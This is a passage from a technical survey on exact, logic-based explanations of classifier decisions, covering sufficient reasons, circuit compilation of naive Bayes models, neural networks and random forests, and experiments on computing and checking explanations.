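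Constraints also mean that a protected feature in a culprit no longer proves that the classifier is biased. Suppose a college admits exactly the graduates of certain schools, and those graduates are exactly the applicants from rich hometowns. Under this constraint {rich hometown} is a culprit for every admission, although the college never looks at hometowns. No decision is biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense, because no two possible applicants differ only in hometown. The culprit does show that school stands in for hometown, which a plain culprit would not. The preferred version could hide this again, because it includes either the school or the hometown, but not both.

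### Culprits that are too long to read

Some culprits are long because the decision depends on many features. In the earlier example of a classifier that requires 10 positive features out of 20, every culprit for the all-positive instance has ten characteristics. Five of these characteristics are nearly sufficient, since 94% of the instances with those five are positive, and with six the share rises to 97%.

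In 2021 two groups, Wäldchen and colleagues and Izza and colleagues, proposed a weaker form of sufficiency. For a threshold t between 0 and 1, a subset γ of an instance δ is *t-sufficient* if at least a fraction t of the instances that contain γ get the same decision as δ. With t = 1 this is ordinary sufficiency.

With t = 3/4, the loan customer's explanations shrink to {¬d} and {i}, because the bank lends to six of the eight applicants with a clean record and six of the eight with a high income. These explanations no longer guarantee a loan, since the bank refuses {d, ¬g, h, i}, who has a high income too. Coherence also fails, because {d} is 3/4-sufficient for refusal, {i} is 3/4-sufficient for a loan, and the applicant {d, g, h, i} has both.

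Like the plain definition, this one counts all combinations equally, so the fraction is not the probability that a real applicant gets the decision.

Finding such sets is harder than finding culprits. Deleting characteristics one at a time works for culprits because adding a characteristic to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. This is not always true below t = 1. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, by Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, gives a small tree as a counterexample. The tree refuses the three instances in which exactly two of the three features are "yes" and accepts the other five. For the instance with three "yes" answers and t = 5/8, the empty set is sufficient because the tree accepts 5/8 of all instances. But dropping any one "yes" from the full instance lowers the fraction accepted from 1 to 1/2, so deletion stops at the first step and returns all three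 characteristics.

Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a shortest t-sufficient set for a decision tree's decision. This holds for every fixed t. A *minimal* set can be found in polynomial time for t = 1, but under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm finds one when t is part of the input.

The second proof starts with a CNF that has two literals per clause and values for some of its variables. The question is whether some of those variables can be unset without lowering the expected number of true clauses, if every unset variable takes a random value. Arenas and colleagues show that this is NP-hard by a reduction from the problem of finding a large clique in a graph. They then turn the formula into a decision tree whose probability of accepting equals the expected fraction of true clauses. The tree can do this by using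 extra features to pick a clause at random and then testing that clause's variables.

The problem is easier for two kinds of tree. In the first, no subtree shares more than a fixed number of features with the rest of the tree, so an algorithm can solve the subtrees almost separately. In the second, changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never turns an acceptance into a refusal, so deleting features one at a time again finds a minimal set. Arenas and colleagues leave open whether shortest sets are hard to find for trees of the second kind. The loan classifier is of this kind if a clean record counts as a "yes".

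For CNF classifiers, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), the problem is hard for NP^PP, a class that contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. For decision trees, even finding a nearly shortest set is hard, which *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) credits Kozachinskiy with proving in 2023. For weighted scores, where all the tasks in the previous section were easy, even computing the fraction exactly is NP-hard, because for the empty set it amounts to counting the positive instances. An algorithm can still estimate this fraction by sampling random instances that contain the set, and the 2025 paper looks for approximate explanations of such models.

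Work on neural networks often weakens the guarantee in another way. *FAME* (2026) uses *distance-restricted* explanations, in which a set of features must guarantee the decision only for inputs close to the instance. A culprit for a handwritten zero then no longer has to cover images of random noise, as a plain culprit does. The guarantee is still certain within the region but does not extend outside it. If no input in the region changes the decision, the only culprit is the empty set, which shows that the decision is stable there but not which pixels it depends on.

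## Compiling trained classifiers into circuits: measured sizes and limits

One linear pass over an OBDD, an SDD or a Decision-DNNF yields the complete reason behind a decision. Training produces tables of probabilities, weights or collections of trees, which must be translated into one of these circuits before the fast methods apply. Researchers have done this for naive Bayes classifiers with dozens of features, small neural networks and random forests of modest size.

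### Naive Bayes classifiers

Chan and Darwiche first presented the basic method in 2003 and describe it in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012). The method builds a decision graph from the top, branching on one feature at a time, and merges two partial instances whenever each way of setting the remaining features gives both the same decision.

The naive Bayes classifier for student admissions from the first section is an example of this. It has prior odds of 0.43, admits anyone whose final odds are at least 1, and uses the following factors.

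| feature | factor if yes | factor if no |
|---|---|---|
| work experience | 9.6 | 0.044 |
| first application | 3.5 | 0.375 |
| passed the exam | 2.67 | 0.71 |
| good grades | 8.8 | 0.034 |

After the first three features there are eight partial instances, with odds between 0.005 and 38.4, and only the grades remain. Good grades lead to admission if the odds so far are at least 0.11. Poor grades lead to admission only if the odds so far are at least 29.7. The eight partial instances therefore fall into three groups:

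- One has odds above 29.7, so the student gets in whatever the grades.
- Four have odds between 0.11 and 29.7, so the grades decide.
- Three have odds below 0.11, so the student is out whatever the grades.

The four in the middle can share a single node that tests the grades. The range from 0.11 to 29.7 is that node's *equivalence interval*.

Nodes higher up get their intervals from their children. First-time applicants with work experience have odds of 14.4 before the exam and grades are considered. If they pass the exam they get in, and if they fail it the grades decide. The same holds for any odds between 11.1 and 42.0, so partial instances at this depth with odds in that range can share the node. Before expanding a partial instance, the algorithm looks for an existing node at the same depth whose interval contains its odds, so it never builds the full tree. Once we drop the tests that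 make no difference, the admissions graph has six nodes, compared with 15 in the full tree.

The merging also limits the size of the graph. With n yes-or-no features, there are at most 2ᵏ nodes at depth k, one for each partial instance. There are also at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1, because raising the odds turns the 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ possible completions from rejections into admissions in a fixed order, so only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 patterns of decisions can occur. Taking the smaller bound at each depth limits the graph to on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, roughly the square root of the number of instances.

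Real classifiers often need far fewer nodes than the bound. Chan and Darwiche compiled a mushroom classifier with 22 features and about 10¹⁴ possible instances into 43,638 nodes, compared with a bound of about 10⁸. A chess endgame classifier with 36 features needed 59,905 nodes, and building a graph of that size took less than five seconds. Classifiers with random parameters were harder to compile. Those with 30 binary features averaged about 66,000 nodes with random feature orders and 50,000 when the features were sorted by their influence on the odds. Shih and colleagues later compiled a classifier that predicts the party of US House members from 16 votes with 91.0% accuracy. Its OBDD has 630 nodes.

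### Bayesian networks with dependent features

In a naive Bayes classifier, the factor for good grades is the same whether or not the student passed the exam. In other Bayesian networks, it can depend on the exam result, so the odds alone are no longer enough to summarize a partial instance.

Shih and colleagues solved this in 2018 for tree-shaped networks, with the decision at the root and the features at the leaves. Their algorithm tests all the features under one branch before it moves to the next. A fully tested branch affects the remaining features only through the odds, so merging works as before. The bound is weaker, at about 2^(3n/4) nodes. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) then covers Bayesian network classifiers in general. Darwiche attributes this step-by-step progress to the merging test, which has to suit the structure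 of the network.

These graphs can be big. One published decision graph over 46 features has 3,693,629 nodes. That is still tiny compared with the number of possible instances, which is at least 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion.

### Neural networks

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compiled networks whose inputs are 0 or 1 and whose neurons output 0 or 1. Such a neuron adds up the weights of its active inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, just as a naive Bayes classifier does with log-odds. One of their examples outputs 1 if

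1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

The neuron outputs 1 if C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, or if C is 1 and both A and B are 1. It computes (¬c ∧ (a ∨ b)) ∨ (c ∧ a ∧ b), which Chan and Darwiche's algorithm can compile.

That algorithm only scales to dozens of inputs, but a faster one works when the weights are whole numbers. In the example, A + B − C ≥ 1 gives the same decisions. A running sum of whole numbers takes a limited number of values, so the OBDD needs at most about n·W nodes, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. To use this on a trained neuron, we round its weights to a few digits.

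Shi and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on single neurons that tell handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 × 16 pixels. The neurons were about 97.8% accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. Each further digit makes the whole-number weights about ten times as large, and with five digits all ten compilations ran out of memory. Culprits computed from a rounded neuron are guaranteed to explain only that neuron's decisions, so the explanations are sure to be exact only if the rounded version is the one deployed.

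The circuit for a whole network connects the neurons' circuits in the same way the neurons are connected. It computes the network's function, but the inputs of its and-gates generally share variables, so it needs a second compilation, which Shi and colleagues did into an SDD. Their main example is a convolutional network with two layers of small filters and one output neuron. They trained it on the digits 0 and 1 with smooth activations, then replaced these with 0/1 steps. The resulting network was 98.74% accurate, and its SDD has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

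This network labels an image 0 whenever three particular pixels are white. For an image of a one, the shortest culprit consists of black patches to the left and right and two white pixels in the centre. Shi and colleagues kept the three white pixels and drew a one with the other 253, and the network still labelled the image 0. When they kept the culprit for the one and drew a zero with the remaining pixels, the network labelled the image 1. A culprit as short as three pixels is good evidence that the network has learned which pixels separate the training images rather than what a zero looks like.

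### What the general compilers take and return

One of the two ways to compile an arbitrary formula is from the bottom up, as the SDD package that Shi and colleagues used does. It starts with an SDD for each input variable and follows the circuit gate by gate, combining the SDDs of each gate's inputs. Combining two SDDs of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s·t. Each step is fast, but the sizes can multiply over a long sequence of steps. CUDD, an older package, does the same for decision diagrams.

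C2D and D4 work from the top down. They take a CNF, pick a variable, and compile what remains for each of its two values. If the remaining clauses split into groups that share no variables, they compile each group separately and join the results with an and-gate. They also store compiled parts for reuse. Suppose they pick D first for the loan classifier. For applicants who have defaulted, g ∧ i remains, which splits into g and i. For the others, h ∨ i remains, and the next variable picked is H. The output is the Decision-DNNF used earlier.

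| tool | input | output |
|---|---|---|
| CUDD | a formula, gate by gate | decision diagram, such as an OBDD |
| SDD package | a circuit, gate by gate | SDD |
| C2D, D4 | a CNF | Decision-DNNF |

Darwiche and Hirth recommend C2D and D4, along with the related miniC2D, for obtaining the circuits that their method requires.

A trained model rarely comes as a CNF, though, and a short CNF often needs extra variables. For a forest, programs add a variable for each tree's vote and more variables to count the votes, because a CNF for a majority vote is exponentially long without them. A compiler treats these variables like features. We can remove them from the finished Decision-DNNF by replacing their literals with true, but a gate that decided on such a variable becomes an ordinary or-gate, and the rewriting from the section on circuits no longer works.

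The remaining circuit is still a DNNF for Δ, which by the De Morgan argument is enough to explain refusals. A second DNNF, compiled from a CNF for ¬Δ, can be used to explain approvals in the same way.

### Random forests

A random forest that takes a majority vote is already close to a formula, and *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* calls the remaining work purely computational. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (2020) encodes each tree as the disjunction of its paths to "yes" leaves, joins the trees with a majority gate, and compiles the result into an OBDD.

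The most recent measurements come from Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*. They build the majority gate from a *sorting network*, which avoids extra variables. Its basic part takes two votes a and b and returns a ∨ b and a ∧ b, which puts any "yes" first. When all the votes are in order, the forest accepts if the vote in the middle is a "yes". With three trees, the middle vote is

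(a ∧ b) ∨ ((a ∨ b) ∧ c),

where a, b and c stand for the circuits of the three trees. With more than two classes, they compare each pair. Class 1 has at least as many votes as class 2 exactly when the votes for class 1, plus the trees that did not vote for class 2, add up to at least the number of trees.

This step is fast, taking at most 7.11 seconds for forests on 19 standard datasets. With 1,000 trees per forest, the largest circuits had 3.8 million nodes in total and took 324 seconds. But the or-gates in these circuits share variables, so a quantifier does not distribute over them.

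Ji and Darwiche therefore run the sorting network a second way, in which every "and" and "or" combines two decision graphs into one. To combine two graphs, the algorithm branches on the feature that one of them tests first, then continues with what is left of both. If one tree splits age at 18 and another splits it at 40, this step alone would create a path for people who are both under 18 and over 40. The algorithm therefore tracks which values are still possible for each feature and drops such paths, because the linear-time construction of the complete reason requires a graph without them.

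The table gives some of their results for trees of depth at most four. Sizes and times are averages per class.

| dataset | features | trees | nodes in the forest | test accuracy | nodes after compilation | seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 2,830 | 98.7% | 39 | 1.1 |
| iris | 4 | 100 | 1,084 | 95.5% | 119 | 3.9 |
| shuttle | 9 | 50 | 1,294 | 99.8% | 29,637 | 126 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,092 | 96.8% | 293,176 | 2,228 |
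| waveform-21 | 21 | 9 | 279 | 82.0% | 341,053 | 156 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 270 | 83.0% | 581,795 | 455 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 403 | 100% | 2,560,011 | 3,155 |

The size of a forest is a poor predictor of the size of its circuit. The threeOf9 forest has ten times as many nodes as the ionosphere forest, but its circuit is about 15,000 times smaller. The nine features in threeOf9 are binary, so there are only 512 possible instances. Numeric features give far more combinations when the trees split them at many thresholds. The glass2 dataset also has nine features, but they are numeric, and its 50 trees compile into a circuit with 402,211 nodes.

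These forests are small compared with those used in practice, which often have hundreds of trees and no depth limit. Ji and Darwiche compiled forests of at least 50 trees for 12 of the 19 datasets, but for waveform-21 they report only nine trees. They have no useful bound on the running time of the combining step. Their program is written in Python, so a faster implementation would save some time, but the graphs would still grow just as quickly with each added tree.

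### Functions that have no small circuit

Better compilers cannot always help, because some short formulas have no small circuit of the required type. Simone Bova and colleagues proved this in 2014 even for DNNFs, the most compact type considered here. Their formulas are CNFs such as (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ …, where each clause joins two of n features and each feature occurs in only a few clauses. If the clauses link the features into a sufficiently well-connected network, known as an *expander*, every DNNF for the formula has size exponential in n. The result does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption.

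A random forest with about two trees per clause can compute such a formula, a construction also used to prove that explaining a forest's refusals is NP-hard. The forest grows linearly with n, while its smallest DNNF grows exponentially.

The lower bound rules out one way of finding this classifier's culprits, but they are still easy to find another way. The formula has no negations, so the CNF rule gives the complete reason for any approval, and the culprits for a refusal are the clauses in which both features are missing.

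Among the tractable types, OBDDs and SDDs can both be exponentially larger than Decision-DNNFs, and a variant of the office with pairs of documents shows why. Suppose the office has three lists, each sorting the same n documents into pairs, and two questions on the form determine which list applies. The applicant needs one document from every pair on that list. A Decision-DNNF starts with the two questions and then handles each pair on the list that applies separately, so its size is proportional to n.

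An OBDD tests the documents in one fixed order, whichever list applies. If the three lists together link the documents into an expander, any cut near the middle of the order separates many pairs on at least one list. As with a bad order for the original office, an OBDD with c separated pairs needs about 2ᶜ nodes. SDDs are large for a similar reason, because they arrange the documents in one fixed tree. Vinall-Smeeth's rectangles give the same bound of 2ᶜ, where c is proportional to n.

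### Checking a compiled circuit

A culprit guarantees the decision only if the circuit agrees with the classifier on every instance, but compilers are complicated programs that can contain mistakes. In *certified compilation*, the compiler also supplies evidence that its output is correct, which a much simpler program can check.

We can check that a DNNF implies a CNF without any extra evidence. For each clause, we set all its literals to false in the circuit and check that the circuit becomes unsatisfiable, which takes one pass per clause. To confirm equivalence, we must also check that the circuit accepts every input the CNF accepts. This is hard in general, because when the circuit is the constant false, it amounts to deciding whether the CNF is unsatisfiable.

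For this half, the compiler can attach a clause to each refusal. The Decision-DNNF for the loan classifier refuses applicants in three places:

| choices that lead to the refusal | clause that they violate |
|---|---|
| d, ¬g | ¬d ∨ g |
| d, ¬i | ¬d ∨ i |
| ¬d, ¬h, ¬i | h ∨ i |

A checker only has to confirm that every path to a refusal violates that refusal's clause. In 2021, Florent Capelli, Jean-Marie Lagniez and Pierre Marquis devised such annotations, with a checker that runs in polynomial time, and modified D4 to produce them. In 2023, Randal Bryant and colleagues published a tool chain that turns a compiler's output into a proof, along with a checker they proved correct in the proof assistant Lean.

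Such a certificate covers only the step from the CNF to the circuit. If a program encoded the forest wrongly as a CNF, the explanations would be wrong even though the certificate was valid.

For naive Bayes classifiers, we can check the decision graph against the trained model. Because each path tests a feature at most once and in a fixed order, we can find the lowest odds of any instance that reaches "admit" and the highest odds of any that reaches "reject" in one pass over the graph. In the admissions example, these odds are 1.29 and 0.41. The threshold of 1 lies between them, so the graph is correct for all 16 students.

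### One compilation for many decisions

Compiling a classifier is slow, but explaining its decisions afterwards is fast. The thyroid forest has three classes, so compiling it took almost two hours, after which listing all the culprits of a decision took about 0.03 seconds on average. If a method without compilation needed one second per decision, compiling would save time overall after about 6,700 decisions. A lender or a hospital can easily make that many, but compiling would not save time for someone who wants to understand a single refusal. Retraining the model also means compiling it again. Solver-based methods, which skip compilation, can handle forests with more trees, according to Ji and Darwiche, but are usually designed to find one explanation at a time.

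With a circuit, one can also answer questions about all instances, which is not possible by searching for one explanation. Shi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to tell ones from twos, starting from different random weights. The first was 98.18% accurate and the second 96.93%. Shi and colleagues used the SDDs to calculate the average number of pixels that must change to overturn a decision, over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

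| | first network | second network |
|---|---|---|
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| average changes needed, all images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| average changes needed, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| most changes needed for any image | 27 | 13 |

The two networks are almost equally accurate, but averaged over all possible images, the first withstands about three times as many pixel changes before its label flips. The second changes its label for some test images when a single pixel changes. Most possible images are random noise, so the test images are a better guide to ordinary use, and the gap between the networks is smaller on them.

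## Experiments that compute culprits and test heuristic explanations against them

The complexity proofs describe only the worst case, so researchers have measured how many culprits an ordinary decision has and how long a computer takes to find them. They first studied decision trees and compiled circuits, and more recently random forests and neural networks. They have also used exact methods to check explanations from faster heuristic programs, and many of those explanations do not guarantee the decision.

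### Decision trees and decision graphs

In 2022 Darwiche and Ji trained ten decision trees on public datasets, most with more than 100 features. They added five large decision graphs that Shih and colleagues had compiled from Bayesian networks. They explained up to 1,000 decisions on test data for each tree and 1,000 decisions on random instances for each graph, for a total of 13,963. Starting from the complete reason, one program listed all the culprits and another listed only the shortest ones. Each had a limit of 60 seconds per decision.

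Listing all the culprits hit the time limit on 2,222 decisions, about one in six, while listing just the shortest ones hit it on 37. The table shows six of the fifteen classifiers, each with 1,000 decisions. The counts are averages per decision.

| classifier | nodes | culprits | shortest culprits | necessary reasons | time-outs, all culprits | time-outs, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (tree) | 726 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
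| gisette (tree) | 231 | 3,288.4 | 95.5 | 31.8 | 486 | 0 |
| nomao (tree) | 932 | 1,640.8 | 2.4 | 38.6 | 156 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (tree) | 6,681 | 1,851.6 | 7.5 | 104.8 | 657 | 8 |
| mooring (graph) | 14,468 | 145.4 | 20.9 | 216.3 | 14 | 7 |
| math-skills (graph) | 3,693,629 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 26 | 0 |

The Fashion-MNIST tree sorts small pictures of clothing into ten classes and tests 734 pixels. The culprit counts cover only the decisions that both programs finished, at most 343 of the 1,000 for this tree. The decisions left out probably have more culprits, which would make the true averages higher.

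The size of a classifier is a poor guide to its number of culprits. The gisette tree has only 231 nodes, but almost half of its decisions hit the time limit. Its decisions have about 32 necessary reasons on average, and there can be thousands of minimal ways to pick a characteristic from each. The math-skills graph has 3.7 million nodes and about ten culprits per decision. This comparison somewhat favors the graphs, because there was no real data for them, and Darwiche and Ji found that random instances were much easier to explain than real ones on the trees.

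The search for the shortest culprits is fast because of the length limit described earlier. The program also simplifies the rest of the formula using the characteristics it has already chosen. For example, once it has chosen i in (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ (g ∧ i)), only ¬d ∨ g remains to be satisfied. On the Fashion-MNIST tree, listing the shortest culprits took 0.035 seconds on average, and listing all culprits took 3.8 seconds. On the mooring graph, however, listing the shortest culprits took longer than listing all of them, at 4.0 seconds against 2.4.

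Necessary reasons were much easier to list. The program that lists all of them hit the limit on 19 decisions, all on graphs, and the program that lists only the shortest ones never did. This fits the theory, since a tree's decision has at most one necessary reason per opposing leaf but can have exponentially many culprits.

### Small circuits and the advantage of SDDs

In *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022) worked with much smaller models. They trained decision trees on 19 datasets with two classes and turned each tree into both a d-DNNF and an SDD. For a random tenth of each dataset, they listed culprits and necessary reasons together, using a SAT solver to propose each new set. Listing them took at most 0.91 seconds per decision on a d-DNNF and 0.14 seconds on an SDD. No decision had more than 34 culprits, so the solver did little work. Huang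 and colleagues warn that solver calls could dominate the running time if a decision had exponentially many explanations.

SDDs were faster partly because of how the software stores them. In an earlier experiment on 11 datasets, Huang and colleagues had found SDDs six times faster to explain than d-DNNFs on average. Their software keeps every SDD in its unique form, in which a formula that is always true or always false is a single node. After fixing some characteristics, the program can therefore tell whether the decision is settled by checking one node, whereas a d-DNNF needs a pass through the whole circuit. In theory, restoring this form after each step can take more than polynomial time, but Huang and colleagues never ran into this problem.

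These times exclude compilation. This hardly matters for the d-DNNFs, because a decision tree of this kind converts directly. A more serious limit is that Huang and colleagues replaced the many-valued features in 11 of the datasets with one yes-or-no feature per value and did not exclude impossible combinations, so some of the culprits may be longer than necessary.

### Random forests after compilation

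The forests that Ji and Darwiche compiled in 2026 are a more demanding test. For each of their 19 datasets, they explained up to 100 test decisions. The table shows averages per decision, and its last column gives the fewest features that must change to overturn the decision.

| dataset | trees | culprits | seconds | necessary reasons | seconds | changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 1.6 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
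| shuttle | 50 | 3.8 | 0.0015 | 5.4 | 0.0007 | 1.15 |
| wine-recog | 25 | 40.3 | 1.3 | 45.0 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| twonorm | 10 | 122.4 | 3.1 | 125.2 | 0.26 | 1.66 |
| ring | 25 | 132.0 | 7.4 | 236.9 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| ionosphere | 16 | 761.0 | 77.3 | 777.9 | 2.9 | 1.73 |

On 17 of the 19 datasets, listing all the culprits of a decision took about three seconds or less. The more important of the two exceptions is Ionosphere, which has 34 features, more than any other dataset in the experiment, and a forest of only 16 trees. Listing the culprits of a dozen of its decisions took about as long as compiling the forest. Compilation is usually slow and the explanations that follow are fast, but the explanations are slow too when each decision has hundreds of culprits.

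Most of these decisions are also easy to overturn. On every dataset, the average number of changes needed was below two. A typical ionosphere decision has hundreds of culprits, yet one or two well-chosen changes overturn it. Someone who wants to know what the decision depends on would learn more from the shortest necessary reasons than from a long list of culprits.

### Asking a solver instead

Compilation computes the answers to every question about a classifier in advance. A program that needs only one culprit can instead query a solver, one set of characteristics at a time, about whether any instance contains that set and gets a different decision.

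The construction from the section on complexity turns the loan rule into a forest of five trees, which lends only if the trees for the clauses h ∨ i, ¬d ∨ g and ¬d ∨ i all vote to accept. To test whether {h, i} guarantees a loan, the program gives a SAT solver these constraints:

- v₁ ⇔ (h ∨ i), v₂ ⇔ (¬d ∨ g) and v₃ ⇔ (¬d ∨ i), where each v stands for a tree's vote
- h and i are true
- at least one of v₁, v₂ and v₃ is false

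The solver finds a solution with d and ¬g, which describes an applicant whom the bank refuses, so {h, i} is not sufficient. If the program fixes ¬d and h instead, all three votes are true and no solution exists, which proves that {¬d, h} is sufficient. The refused applicant {d, ¬g, h, i} differs from the loan customer only in the default, so every culprit behind the customer's loan must contain ¬d, and the program doesn't need to test that characteristic again.

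According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Izza and Marques-Silva showed in 2021 that an encoding of this kind makes it practical to find culprits for random forests. The survey also reports that finding a minimal set takes one query per characteristic with the deletion algorithm, while finding a shortest one requires repeated optimization. The program proposes a smallest set that includes, for every counterexample found so far, a characteristic on which that counterexample differs from the instance. If the solver finds a new counterexample, the program proposes again. The first proposal for which the solver finds no counterexample is a shortest culprit, because every culprit must meet the same condition and no smaller set does.

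*Boosted trees*, another common kind of ensemble, add up numbers instead of counting votes. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) uses a variable for each tree's output and an implication for each path. For example, an implication might be that if age is below 30 and income is at least 50,000, then the first tree's output is 0.4. The solver then looks for an instance that has the given characteristics but whose total score leads to another class.

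Alternatively, a MaxSAT solver, which looks for the best solution rather than any solution, can find the lowest total that the given characteristics allow. If even that total leaves the class unchanged, the set is sufficient. Adding up the lowest output of each tree would be quicker, but the result can be too low. Suppose one tree gives two points only for a high income and another gives two points only for a low income. Their lowest outputs add up to zero, but the trees together always give two points because income cannot be both high and low. Most of the solver's work is ruling out such impossible combinations.

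Some of these methods are available in software such as PyXAI, a Python library for explaining decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. There are fewer options for neural networks, and *FAME* lists the scarcity of open-source libraries as one obstacle to the wider use of exact explanations.

### Neural networks

For a neural network, a *verifier* replaces the SAT solver. It tries to prove that the network assigns no input in some region to another class. For an image, the region usually contains all pictures in which the pixels of the proposed set keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most a small amount, such as 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

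Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate such a proof with a tiny network. For the inputs 0, 1 and 1, it scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it chooses class 2. Suppose we fix inputs 2 and 3 and let input 1 vary from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron adds up the inputs with weights 2, 2 and 1, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Passing ranges like this through the rest of the network puts the score for class 1 between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so inputs 2 and 3 guarantee the decision, although input 3 is enough by itself.

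Each proof takes longer on a larger network, so Bassan and colleagues begin with a smaller one. They merge neurons that behave alike and widen the ranges to cover the error this causes. Any set that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original, but the reverse can fail. When they merge three hidden neurons of the tiny network into one and fix only input 3, the score for class 1 lies between 4 and 28 and the score for class 2 between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so the test can't show that input 3 is sufficient. If they merge only two of the three neurons, the ranges shrink to 8–22 and 37–55, which no longer overlap, so input 3 is proved sufficient.

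The method finds the same culprit as the deletion algorithm on the full network, but in less time. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), and from six and a half hours to just under three hours on GTSRB (German traffic signs).

Much of this time comes from the number of queries. VeriX, which applies the deletion algorithm to neural networks, makes one query per pixel. *FAME* and *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) both identify this as a bottleneck. A 50 × 50 image needs 25 times as many queries as a 10 × 10 image. Adding layers to the network slowed VeriX only moderately.

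Dropping many pixels at once is unsafe if the program has only tested them one by one. The loan customer could lose either her home or her high income, but not both. To handle this, *FAME* calculates the most that each pixel could help each rival class. Each rival has a budget, which is the amount of help it can get before the proof fails. In one of the paper's examples, two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20.

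| | help for rival 1 (budget 10) | help for rival 2 (budget 20) | largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| pixel 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| pixel 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| pixel 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The program starts with the pixel that uses the smallest share, so it frees pixel 3 and then pixel 1. Together they use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Pixel 2 would bring the first total to 12, so it stays fixed for now. The program then recalculates the help for the smaller region that remains, which often allows it to free more pixels.

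Each entry in the table gives the average set size and the average time. VeriX+ is an improved version of VeriX that tests groups of pixels, and its results are culprits for the region in question. The sets from *FAME* alone are sufficient but may contain redundant pixels, which a final run of VeriX+ removes.

| network | VeriX+ alone | *FAME* alone | *FAME*, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
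| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

On three of the four networks, *FAME* alone produced shorter sets than VeriX+, although only the VeriX+ sets are guaranteed to be minimal. This is possible because a minimal set can be far longer than the shortest one, and the two programs drop pixels in different orders.

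The networks are small by current standards. The fully connected MNIST network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each and is 93.8% accurate. *FAME* also reports the first explanations of this kind for a deeper residual network on CIFAR-10, but its bounds become looser as networks get deeper. The averages in the table leave out images whose label cannot change within the region, since their only culprit is the empty set.

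A set of 225 pixels covers more than a quarter of an MNIST image, even though the other pixels can change only slightly. If they could change freely, the shortest culprit would be at least as long. The compiled network with the three-pixel culprit had an easier task, since it only had to tell zeros from ones.

### Why the hardness proofs still hold

Programs found culprits for random forests and neural networks, and shortest culprits for decision trees, often within seconds, although all these tasks are NP-hard. The hardness proof for forests relies on forests that encode arbitrary CNFs, and training isn't designed to produce such forests. In a trained forest, fixing a few characteristics often determines the votes of many trees, so the solver has little to search.

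The search for shortest culprits exploits a similar regularity. The computation it needs depends heavily on the length of the shortest culprit, and a low limit on length was evidently enough for most decisions in Darwiche and Ji's experiment, though there were 37 time-outs.

The fast methods for neural networks avoid the hard problem in another way, by using a test that is sometimes inconclusive. They bound the network's outputs in one pass through the network, and the theory doesn't rule out a fast test of this kind. When the bounds are too loose, *FAME* keeps a pixel it could have dropped, so its explanation is longer but still guarantees the decision within the region. Removing the last redundant pixels requires exact queries, which is why the final run of VeriX+ took most of the time on both convolutional networks.

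No such trick helps with listing all the culprits when there are millions of them, because just writing them down takes too long. This is probably why the runs on Fashion-MNIST and gisette timed out.

### Checking heuristic explanations

Some widely used explainers only need to run the model on sampled inputs. LIME fits a simple weighted formula to the model's outputs near the instance and reports the features with the largest weights. Anchors looks for a set of characteristics such that nearly all sampled instances containing it get the same decision, so its output resembles a culprit. Both work on any model, even one available only through a website, but neither guarantees anything about the instances it did not sample. If one in every 1,000 instances containing a set gets a different decision, a sample of 100 will miss all of them about 90% of the time.

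A solver can test such a set with one query, and the deletion algorithm can then repair it. Suppose a heuristic explains the loan customer's approval by {h, i}, and the query shows that this set is insufficient. The algorithm starts from the whole instance and tries to drop the characteristics outside {h, i} first. It can drop ¬g but not ¬d. It then drops h, which is now redundant, and ends with the culprit {¬d, i}.

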